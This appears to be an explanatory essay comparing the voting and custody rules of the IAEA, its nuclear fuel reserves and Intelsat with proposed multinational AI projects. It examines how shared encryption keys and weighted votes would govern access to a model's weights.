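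The Commission must complete its first yearly review of the regulation by 31 December 2026 and report to the Council on whether giving Russia access to the money would still endanger the EU's economy. The regulation sets no deadline for a vote after the review. Even if the Commission found that the danger had passed, the reserves would remain frozen until it proposed a release and at least fifteen governments agreed.

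## The International Atomic Energy Agency: majority votes and nuclear fuel released by rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. No member has a veto, and a simple majority decides most questions, including whether a country has broken its obligations.

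The IAEA also controls access to two reserves of uranium for reactor fuel, one in Russia and one in Kazakhstan, kept for countries whose normal suppliers cut them off. The Board set the conditions for release in advance, and the IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets them, so a country that needs the uranium does not have to win a vote. This is probably the closest existing arrangement between states to keeping an AI model locked and letting members use it on agreed terms.

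### The Baruch Plan

The first proposal for an international atomic agency was far more ambitious. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Governments could carry out safer activities, such as running small research reactors, under licence. The authority would spread its plants across many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, all the others would be alerted and would still have plants on theirs.

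President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch added a clause on punishment. On 14 June 1946 he said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. It also expected to lose votes, since of the commission's twelve members only Poland reliably sided with it. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security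 Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan never took effect.

Acheson thought the clause on the veto would achieve little except a Soviet refusal. He reasoned that if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to choose between war and accepting the breach, however they voted. This is a good argument about punishment, but it is weaker when applied to custody, because an authority that physically held the uranium could withhold it without going to war, at least until somebody tried to take it by force.

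In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a smaller version, in which governments would deposit some of their nuclear material with an agency that would store it for peaceful use. The IAEA's founding Statute came into force in 1957 and still contains this idea. The Statute, as printed in MCIS/CNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2010), lets members decide how much material to offer and whether to store it themselves. Once they offer it, they must deliver it to another member "without delay" if the IAEA asks, and they cannot choose the project that receives it. The IAEA may not concentrate large amounts of bomb-grade or reactor-grade material in any one country or region. Members never deposited material on the scale Eisenhower intended, and the IAEA became mainly an inspectorate.

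### Thirty-five votes and no veto

Under the Statute, the Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the amount of the budget and a simple majority for almost everything else. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* also requires two-thirds to choose a Director General, change the rules, or reopen a decision within four months. The Board can extend the two-thirds requirement to other subjects by a simple majority. Removing the requirement for choosing a Director General would mean changing the rules, which takes two-thirds.

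Both thresholds apply only to yes and no votes, so abstentions are ignored. A tied proposal fails. The quorum is two-thirds of the 35 governors, or 24. If only 24 attend and ten abstain, eight yes votes can pass an ordinary resolution that binds the whole Board. If all 35 vote, 18 noes block an ordinary decision and 12 block one that needs two-thirds.

The most advanced nuclear states have no extra votes, but their seats on the Board are more secure. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the leading member in any of the eight regions that has none of those ten. Three regions usually qualify, which makes thirteen designated members. The General Conference, made up of all the IAEA's members, elects the other 22 for two-year terms, and most of these cannot stand again immediately for the same kind of seat. Designated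 members serve for one year but can be designated again every year, so the United States, Russia and the other leading nuclear states never have to leave. The Board itself judges who is most advanced, which favours those already on it.

The designated members hold thirteen seats, one more than they need to block a budget or the appointment of a Director General if they vote together. They are five seats short of blocking an ordinary decision, and they seldom agree, because they include the United States, Russia and China. Any one of them can lose a vote. Their protection is much weaker than a permanent member's veto in the Security Council, and it depends on their technology rather than on a list of countries drawn up in 1945.

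The Statute gives no country a veto over amendments either. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference and acceptance by two-thirds of all members, and a member that dislikes the result may leave. In practice, the acceptances are hard to collect. In 1999 the General Conference approved enlarging the Board from 35 seats to 43, but too few members have accepted the amendment for it to take effect.

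The great powers could accept these rules because the Board has little power over them. The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-armed let inspectors into civilian sites voluntarily and can exclude their weapons programmes from inspection. If the Board finds that another country has broken its obligations, the Board can cut off the IAEA's own assistance and report the country to the Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions, and any of its permanent members can veto them.

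### Consensus and the votes on Iran

The Board prefers not to vote. The chair usually announces a decision once nobody objects, so each member can informally delay a decision but has no right to stop a vote. Decisions on Iran have been the main exception. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, the inspection and accounting rules that let the IAEA check its nuclear material. DW reports that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined.

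France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the next three resolutions. The tallies come from Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) and Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026).

| Date | Purpose of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
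|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demand full compliance and information on enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demand access and a complete account of the uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Each of the four resolutions drew only three votes against, so four in favour would have been enough to pass it. Each won a majority of the whole Board, but none received 24 votes, so all four would have failed under a 24-of-35 key-share quorum, the last by a single vote.

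In both 2026 votes, one member could not vote because it had not paid its contributions. The Statute suspends the vote of a member that owes two years' worth of contributions. A missing vote does less harm here than in an IMF quota increase, because the Board counts only the votes cast.

After the September vote, Iran's mission complained that the resolution was "nonconsensually adopted". The rules do not require consensus, but the complaint reflects a real expectation of it. The Board outvoted Russia and China, but Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges action by the Security Council unlikely because the two countries voted against. When the Board last reported Iran, in February 2006, both voted in favour, and the Council went on to impose sanctions. In a joint statement with Iran, the two countries said that the 2026 referral "lacks a legal basis".

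Despite the votes, inspectors still have no access to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Inspectors have been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025, when the stockpile included 440.9 kilograms at up to 60 percent purity. The Board can state its findings quickly because it needs only a simple majority, but its vote does not enable the IAEA to enter a site that a government has closed.

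### One vote short in 2009

A two-thirds majority proved harder to reach in 2009, when the Board had to replace Mohamed ElBaradei as Director General. In March, most industrialised countries supported Yukiya Amano of Japan, while many developing countries preferred Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. Governors voted repeatedly by secret ballot. Amano came within one vote of two-thirds, but no candidate reached it, and the Board reopened nominations.

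The Board voted again on 2 July with additional candidates. After several rounds Amano won by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. The abstention did not count, so he needed two-thirds of 34 votes, which is 23. If the governor who abstained had voted no, Amano would have needed 24 and lost. One government could end the deadlock by abstaining, without supporting him.

ElBaradei's term ran until the end of November, so the Board's failure to elect a successor in March did not leave the post vacant. The same threshold would have been riskier if the post had been vacant, because the Director General runs the inspections and, under the arrangement the Board approved later that year, also decides who gets fuel.

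### Two reserves of reactor fuel

Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium (LEU). Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant raises this to between 3 and 5 percent. Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* explains that relatively small modifications would let the same plant make uranium for weapons. States that already enrich uranium therefore want few others to start. But a state without a plant worries that its suppliers might cut it off for political reasons, which gives it a reason to build its own.

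A fuel reserve is meant to remove that reason. The Board has approved two. Russia proposed one in 2007, consisting of 120 tonnes of LEU at Angarsk in Siberia, enough to fill a typical large reactor twice. Nuclear Engineering International values the reserve at about $250 million. Russia owns the uranium and pays for its storage and inspection. The other reserve belongs to the IAEA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered $50 million for it in 2006 on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. The American investor Warren Buffett supplied NTI's money, and the United States, the EU, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway pledged the rest.

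The Board considered both plans in June 2009 and approved neither, because several developing countries objected. In November Russia asked for a vote on its own plan, which passed by 23 votes to 8, with three abstentions and Azerbaijan absent. The opponents were Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela (Horner, *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*). If the Board had kept to consensus, any one of them could have held up the plan indefinitely.

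The Board approved the IAEA's own reserve on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* lists the votes by country, and none of the eight earlier opponents voted yes. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and the other three had left the Board. American diplomats had lobbied for months, and some governments had disliked the hurried vote on Angarsk more than the plan itself, but part of the apparent agreement came from the rotation of seats.

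India moved from abstaining to voting yes. It could not draw on the reserve because it keeps some of its nuclear sites outside IAEA inspection, but it hoped to take part as a supplier. States could support the reserve for different reasons, even if they did not want its fuel.

### Release without a vote

Johan Rautenbach, the IAEA's legal adviser, had set out the choice in *Roles of the Agency* in 2006, before either plan reached the Board. He started from a clause in the Statute under which members' material "shall be used as determined by the Board of Governors". He concluded that the Board could either apply its criteria to each request itself or write them once and let the Director General apply them. He preferred the second method because the Board's members might include the governments whose political quarrel had caused the shortage. He also thought the criteria had to be the same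 for every state.

The Board followed this advice for both reserves. The IAEA describes the conditions for the reserve in Kazakhstan, and Horner's account and Harvey's *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* describe those for Angarsk.

| | IAEA reserve, Kazakhstan | Russian reserve, Angarsk |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the request | Exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a power plant, and the state cannot get LEU elsewhere | A disruption unrelated to unpaid bills or to the state's non-proliferation record |
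| Past conduct | The IAEA's latest report found no diversion of declared nuclear material | The IAEA has found no diversion of declared nuclear material |
| Open questions | No issue about the state's safeguards is before the Board | The same |
| Inspections | A comprehensive safeguards agreement | All the state's peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards |
| Payment | The full cost of restocking | The market price, in advance |

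A state that receives LEU from the Kazakh reserve may use it only to make fuel for a power reactor. The state may not enrich the LEU further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees. These conditions still apply after release, and inspectors can check compliance because reactor fuel is heavy, countable and easy to recognise.

The Director General must keep the Board informed about each request but does not need its approval. If the Board voted on each request, the state in need would have to win a majority, and a tie would block the release. Under the present rule, a state that meets the conditions gets the fuel unless its opponents can get a majority of the Board to intervene. They could try, because any Board member can call a meeting, normally at 72 hours' notice, and the Statute places the Director General under the Board's control. The delegation therefore protects a state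 against a few hostile governments, but hardly against a hostile majority. A simple majority could presumably also rewrite the criteria for the IAEA's own reserve.

In March 2011 the Board endorsed a third scheme, based on a British proposal, that involves no stockpile. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a supplier state promises in advance not to interrupt deliveries to a particular customer. Harvey explains that once the Director General certifies that the customer meets similar conditions, the supplier must issue the export licences. No court could punish a supplier that refused; the supplier would only find it harder to deny that its reasons were political. A reserve, by contrast, supplies the customer with uranium.

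### Custody and transit

If the Director General approves a request for uranium from Angarsk, Russia has to transport the uranium across the country to St Petersburg. There it becomes the IAEA's property, and the IAEA immediately passes it on to the customer. Harvey notes that the main nuclear suppliers' export rules cover transfers between states, so briefly giving ownership to an international organisation might avoid them.

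The IAEA has no way of collecting the uranium, which is in Siberia and belongs to Russia until it reaches the port. The agreement obliges Russia to deliver it, and Russia's ambassador to the IAEA said that the Director General would decide and "No one can interfere with this process". But the promise to deliver is least reliable for a country that has quarrelled with Russia.

The reserve in Kazakhstan reduces this problem, because the IAEA already owns the uranium. It bought 90 tonnes on the open market from Kazakhstan's state company and Orano of France, which arrived in 2019. The uranium is stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* reports that Kazakhstan operates the store and that its authorities are responsible for safety and security.

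Kazakhstan volunteered to host the reserve. It is the world's largest uranium producer, Ulba had handled similar material for decades, and no other country had declared an interest by the time of the vote in 2010. But Kazakhstan is landlocked. Before the project could go ahead, the Board had to approve two agreements in 2015, a hosting agreement with Kazakhstan and one with Russia on moving the uranium across its territory. A transit agreement with China followed in 2017. Neither neighbour votes on individual releases, but either could obstruct a shipment by breaking its agreement.

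| | IAEA reserve, Kazakhstan | Russian reserve, Angarsk |
|---|---|---|
| Who can release | The Director General, if the state meets the conditions | The same, and Russia must then deliver |
| Who can block | The Director General, by finding a condition unmet; probably a majority of the Board | The same |
| Who could obstruct a shipment in practice | Kazakhstan or a transit country | Russia |
| Default outcome | The uranium stays in store | The uranium stays in store |
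| Custodian | Kazakhstan, for the IAEA as owner | Russia, as owner |

There is no public record of a release from either reserve. The plant at Ulba has said that nobody has asked for the uranium there, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The Board expected requests to be rare and wanted the reserves to leave the commercial market alone, so the lack of releases does not mean they have failed. A guarantee can reassure governments even if nobody claims on it. But no Director General has yet had to release fuel against the wishes of a powerful member, so the most important part of the design is untested.

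### A threat to the right to enrich?

The governments that opposed Angarsk feared for their rights under Article IV of the NPT, which lets parties develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. They had some reason to, because early versions of the idea would have given fuel only to countries that renounced enrichment. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear activities by calling them sensitive.

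Supporters responded by changing the text, which on paper meets the objection completely. The plan for the IAEA's reserve says that receiving LEU "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel industry. Neither reserve requires a recipient to close an enrichment plant or to accept the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of inspection rules.

The political suspicion is harder to dismiss. Harvey writes that the critics "are not mistaken" in thinking that the main promoters want fewer enrichment plants under national control. A future supplier could point to the reserves and ask why a country still needs its own plant. So far no rule backs that argument, so a country can ignore it. A drawback of the concession is that a government that wants an enrichment plant for prestige, or for the option of building a bomb, can have both the plant and the guarantee.

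John Ritch, a former American ambassador to the IAEA who headed the World Nuclear Association, doubted that the reserves would ever be useful. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* quotes him as saying that nobody had explained why governments would refuse fuel to a country that kept its commitments and then supply it through the IAEA. His objection is strong against the promises of 2011 and fairly strong against Angarsk. It is weaker against the reserve in Kazakhstan, because the suppliers have already sold the uranium and do not have to agree again.

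But the reserves hold LEU as uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must convert and make into fuel for the particular reactor. Few countries have such factories, and a government that had refused to sell enriched uranium might also refuse to make the fuel. A state with permission to unlock an AI model would be in a similar position if it had no suitable chips to run the model.

### Where politics comes back in

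By contrast, Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's inspections, thought the drafts' conditions were too weak and the Director General was poorly placed to apply them (*Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, 2009). The IAEA does not see commercial fuel contracts. If a supplier stops deliveries and says that the customer broke the contract, a panel of three arbitrators usually decides who is right, which can take months or years.

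The wording for the Kazakh reserve partly avoids this difficulty. In the draft, the test was whether the disruption had technical or commercial causes. In the final version, it is whether the circumstances are exceptional, which the Director General can judge without deciding who broke a contract. The new test is also vaguer, and a cautious Director General could use it to refuse almost anyone.

Goldschmidt also objected that a state could qualify if the IAEA had found no diversion of declared material, even if the IAEA suspected it of hiding other material. He wanted recipients to accept the Additional Protocol, or at least to be under no such suspicion. The Board added neither condition, but it did require comprehensive safeguards for the IAEA's own reserve, which the draft had left out.

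Another change made it easier to exclude a state. The draft excluded a state if a specific report about its safeguards was before the Board. The final criteria refer to any safeguards "issues" under consideration. The broader wording covers more genuine problems, but also accusations that do not come from the IAEA's inspectors.

Harvey replies to doubts about the IAEA's neutrality by pointing out that a majority of the Board could reject a spurious accusation. This protects a state better than a body where one hostile member could block release, but the accused state would have to find that majority during a fuel shortage. Under the Board's rules, any IAEA member can put an item on the provisional agenda, even if it has no seat on the Board. The Board can remove the item when it adopts the agenda, but a tied vote leaves it on.

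Iran's case shows that the condition can also work as intended. The Board has been considering Iran's safeguards record for more than twenty years, and few would argue that the country should receive guaranteed uranium while inspectors cannot find the uranium it already has. The exclusion does Iran little harm, because Russia supplies the fuel for its only large power reactor under a separate contract. A weaker state with one reactor and one unfriendly supplier would have more to lose from a doubtful accusation. The IAEA has never had to decide whether a request from a single government is enough to put an issue "under consideration" and so block access to the reserve.

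## Intelsat and a proposed AI project modelled on it

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned the first global system of communications satellites. Its members paid for the satellites together and voted roughly in proportion to their investment. In 1964 the United States had 61 percent of the votes, so it could block any important decision but could not pass one without support from some of its partners. A second treaty, in force from 1973, capped the United States' share at 40 percent and ended its veto.

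In January 2026 William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposed a multinational AI project modelled on Intelsat. The United States would have most of the votes, and nine founding states would each hold a share of the key to the model's weights. Six of the other founders could decrypt the weights without the American key share, even if the United States had vetoed their release in a vote.

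### Why the United States shared its lead

In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how President Kennedy, looking for a quick success, adopted the ideas of a moon landing and a global satellite system from a report by his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson.

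The telephone company AT&T was already planning a satellite system, which would mainly have connected rich countries. The US government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because these need only simple ground stations that poorer countries could afford. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) to build such a system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

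Comsat could probably have done this without partners. It raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before the other countries signed anything. But foreign governments had to build ground stations or allow others to build them, and a system imposed by the United States would have lost much of its propaganda value. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

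The American government kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. It also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance the Europeans. The negotiators finished in two years, partly because they agreed to settle the permanent rules later.

### Twelve and a half points more

The interim agreement of August 1964 gave each member votes equal to its percentage of the investment. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists the United States at 61.0 percent, Britain at 8.4, and France and West Germany at 6.1 each. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 percent, apparently by transposing two digits. The shares followed forecasts of international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls also counted, and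 those involving Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

A committee of the larger investors and groups of smaller ones ran Intelsat. It had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast settled ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, including the choice of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the price of using the system. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. At the start, the United States had 61 percent of the vote, so these decisions needed 73.5 percent. The other members together had 39 percent, so they could not pass any of these decisions without the United States, but the United States needed almost a third of their votes.

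The European members together had 30.5 percent, while Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent. With the support of these three but no European member, the United States could reach only 69.5 percent. If sixty days passed without agreement on the type of satellite for the global system, or on a budget item, contract or launch for its first stages, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, which lowered the threshold to exactly 69.5 percent. The Europeans could delay these decisions for sixty days but could not stop them unless one of the other three countries sided with them. The match is so exact that the negotiators almost certainly intended it. They used the same 8.5 points for the meeting quorum, so the Europeans could not prevent a vote by staying away either.

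A threshold set as a margin over the largest vote changes as shares change, unlike a fixed percentage. New members reduced existing members' shares proportionally, but the agreement limited the newcomers' original shares to 17 percent in total. At that limit, the United States would have had about 50.6 percent of the vote, and the threshold for important decisions would have fallen to about 63.1 percent. The United States would have lost its veto only if its share had fallen to 43.75 percent, because the other members together could then have outvoted it by the required 12.5 points.

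The United States had influence beyond its votes because an American company, Comsat, managed the satellites for all the members and American rockets launched them. The members owned the system in undivided shares, so no government could claim a particular satellite, but each country could own and run its own ground stations. If the committee could not agree, it might have to postpone a new satellite or a contract, but the existing satellites kept working. A deadlock was therefore expensive but seldom urgent, much like a deadlock over the IMF's quota increases.

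### Giving up the majority

The interim agreement required the United States to convene a conference on permanent arrangements, which were supposed to take effect by January 1970. Until they did, the interim rules would stay in force. This default favoured the United States, whose negotiators had wanted to prolong the interim period for as long as possible. The permanent arrangements took effect three years late.

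Forethought's history suggests that the Americans never expected to keep their position. They traded long-term influence for speed and control over the first big decisions, above all the choice of satellite. By 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing, so they already had most of what they wanted. They also expected their technological lead to shrink, which would make a later bargain worse for them. The compromise behind the members' new treaty came from Japan and Australia, two of the countries the United States had brought in to balance Europe.

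Under the 1971 agreement, whose voting article the Japanese space agency JAXA publishes, votes now depended on a member's use of the satellites, and no governor on the new board could cast more than 40 percent of the vote. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors. For example, if the United States accounted for 50 percent of the use and there were 20 other governors, each of them would gain half a percentage point, which would matter much more to a governor with 2 percent than to one with 10 percent.

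A substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could always block the first route. But on a board of 24, any 21 governors could use the second, even if the United States was one of the three opponents. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to block a decision. To pass one by the first route, it needed at least three others holding nearly 27 percent of the votes between them.

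| | 1964 rule | 1964 rule after 60 days, for some decisions | 1971 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 61% at first | 61% at first | At most 40% |
| Needed for an important decision | 12.5 points more than the largest member (73.5% at first) | 8.5 points more than the largest member (69.5% at first) | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Can the United States block alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
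| Smallest group that can block without it | Members with over 26.5% | Members with over 30.5% | Four governors with over a third of the votes |

Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept for a multilateral project in a strategically important technology, and Intelsat's record partly supports this. The organisation had nearly all of the international satellite market for more than a decade, and its members privatised it only in 2001, after competition from regional satellites and undersea cables. Intelsat is weaker evidence that a leading state will give up control of its most powerful technology. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their classified traffic, so the United States never had to put its most sensitive communications under the committee's control. The United States also gave up a majority that it expected to lose, whereas a country with the most advanced AI might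 expect its lead to grow.

### Fifty-two percent of the equity

MacAskill calls his project "Intelsat for AGI". He wrote the plan in detail so that others could criticise it, and thinks the specifics are almost certainly wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan could join later, but he leaves it out at first to make it easier for China to become a member.

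Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop AI. Members' equity in the project would determine their votes.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

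Half of the reserved 10 percent would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. A country could be in good standing without joining, as long as it did not attack members or train very large models without permission.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

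If all the equity carried votes, the United States could block any major decision, because the other members would together have only 48 percent of the vote, short of the two-thirds required. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 points, or about three-tenths of the other members' votes, close to the proportion it needed under Intelsat's interim rule. The nine founders together would have 67 percent, a third of a point above the threshold. If united, they could pass a decision without outside support, but they would need other members' votes if they lost any founder that held more than a third of a point.

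These figures change because some of the equity carries no votes. Companies and individuals can buy shares but cannot vote. The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the equity reserved for non-members may carry no votes either. If the two-thirds is a share of the votes that members can cast, the American position is much stronger.

| Who has votes | American share of votes | Further points of equity needed for two-thirds |
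|---|---|---|
| All holders of equity | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except non-members in good standing | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except companies that have bought half of the equity for sale | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| All except companies that have bought all of the equity for sale | 67.5% | None |
| The nine founders only | 77.6% | None |

If unsold equity carries no votes, the United States would also have 67.5 percent of the votes before any of the 23 percent was sold. It could therefore have a two-thirds majority by itself in the project's first years, when the members would be choosing a company and deciding what values to train into the model. Only the condition that six founders must agree would protect the other founders.

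The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty itself, but it omits both the split key and the condition about the founders. These omissions are probably drafting mistakes, since the proposal elsewhere promises "meaningful constraints on US power" for the most important decisions. But if governments signed the draft as it stands, the United States could at times release the weights or rewrite the treaty alone.

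Intelsat's interim rule would have avoided the problem. Under that rule, a major decision would need 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote, so the United States would always need partners, no matter how much of the equity lost its votes.

Another gap is that the draft's list of major decisions does not include approving large training runs outside the project. The draft forbids members to train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) unless the project approves and they accept oversight. If a simple majority is enough for approval, the United States could give its own companies permission.

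### Six of nine keys

Two-thirds of the project's founders would have to cooperate to decrypt the model weights. The newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* names Shamir's secret sharing as a possible method. If each of the nine founders held one share, any six of them could decrypt the weights together.

A country's votes do not affect its key share. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 percent of the equity in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 percent. That would be too little for a seat on the project's board, which requires more than 1 percent of the investment, but New Zealand would have the same key share as the United States.

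Of the 84 possible groups of exactly six founders, 28 leave out the United States. Any four founders can block decryption, including the four chip-supply countries acting together. The Five Eyes countries together hold most of the equity but are one key share short of unlocking the model by themselves.

| | Vote in the main proposal | Vote in the draft treaty | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Two-thirds of votes | Six of nine founders |
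| Can the United States block alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the United States act alone? | No | Yes, if enough equity carries no votes | No |
| Can the other eight founders act without it? | No | No | Yes |
| Can any four of those eight block? | Yes | Not by themselves | Yes |

Under the main proposal, every successful vote has the support of at least six founders, who also hold enough shares to carry it out. But six founders could also use their shares after a vote fails. If the United States vetoed a plan to run the model in Japan, six other founders could break the treaty by combining their shares and decrypting the weights. They would have somewhere to run the model, since half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States.

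The draft treaty has the opposite problem. The United States could win a vote to release the weights but hold only one of the six shares needed to do so. The other founders would have to decide whether a vote they had lost obliged them to hand over their shares.

Requiring the American share every time, along with any five others, would close the first gap. The encryption would still prevent the United States from using the key alone, as intended, but the United States could lock its partners out by refusing to take part or by leaving the project. The mismatch therefore gives the other founders some protection against being cut off, although the proposal justifies the encryption only as a defence against an American takeover. An American government would probably notice this and might refuse to join unless its share was always required.

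As with any shared key, the machines running the model would still hold readable weights. Half of those machines would be in the United States, probably managed by an American company. If the US government seized a data centre while the model was running, it could read the weights without anyone's key share.

In response, the proposal would give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches for the data centres. It does not specify whether one government could use them alone. If one could, any founder could stop the model from running, although none could stop six others from decrypting it. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter describes a milder version, suggested by his colleague Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The other founders could then reduce the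 computing power available for an American takeover, but could not end the takeover.

### Would governments accept it?

MacAskill argues that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, its allies would have almost no say, so even a small share of the votes and one-ninth of the key would be an improvement for them. The United States would share the cost and gain access to foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Because it could make ordinary decisions alone, it would not have to wait for eight other governments during a crisis. The project might also get far enough ahead of its competitors to slow down when development became dangerous.

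The allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. Europe had no comparable satellites to withhold then, but the Dutch company ASML is now the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to stop supplying such equipment or to build a competing project. He admits that these threats seem unlikely today and thinks they would become more believable if governments expected AGI soon.

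Some evidence suggests that allies accept weighted votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) points out that Britain and the Netherlands, both founders in MacAskill's plan, joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3 percent and 1 percent of the votes. But governments may accept a small share of the votes more easily in a bank than in a project that could determine their military security. In ITER, the international fusion experiment, the European Union has about 45 percent of the votes and the other members around 10 percent each, but many important questions require unanimity.

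Most of the world would have little reason to regard nine rich countries as legitimate. MacAskill calls the membership unrepresentative and unjust, and defends it only as perhaps the best that is politically possible. Excluding China from the founders could also encourage the race the project is supposed to end. Good standing would bring a country cheap access to some models, some of the profits and a promise that members will not use AI against its sovereignty. But the founders could vote to revoke that standing, and the country might have no say, so a government that distrusted them would take a considerable risk.

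Military use makes all of this harder for an AI project than it was for Intelsat. American export rules limited what Intelsat could learn from military satellites, and an AI model that can plan cyberattacks or design weapons cannot easily be separated from a civilian version. Some of the researchers' earlier ideas, such as giving only a few founders full access to the technology, would reduce the risk of leaks but also give other members less reason to pay.

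The plan would also copy Intelsat's interim period. Members would make permanent arrangements within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's partners could wait because delay favoured them. If AI starts to speed up AI research, five years after AGI could be far too late for the smaller founders to renegotiate, since whoever controlled the data centres might no longer need their money, chips or researchers. The smaller founders would do better to get the final voting rule in writing at the start.

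MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project. According to the footnotes, he now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself relatively slowly and that commercial incentives will lead companies to work out how to align AI with human intentions. Both would weaken the case for a government monopoly.

### How other AI proposals would decide

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a partnership of mid-sized powers without the United States or China. It sets no voting threshold and no rule for keeping the weights. It calls for "agile and streamlined" governance, with appointed managers who can act quickly under the member states' oversight. It lets the founders choose whether to license their models, run them centrally or release them openly.

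With no member as dominant as the United States, the partners might find it easier to agree on equal key shares. But the plan has fewer core facilities than members, so some states would depend on machines in other countries. According to the blueprint, members with different interests would find it hard to keep refusing to share the technology at all. That depends on what happens when members disagree. If the weights stay locked until everyone agrees, having more members with different interests makes a refusal easier.

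*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the opposite purpose of stopping governments and companies from developing AI far beyond human ability. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that could act only by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. The council could admit more members, each with its own veto.

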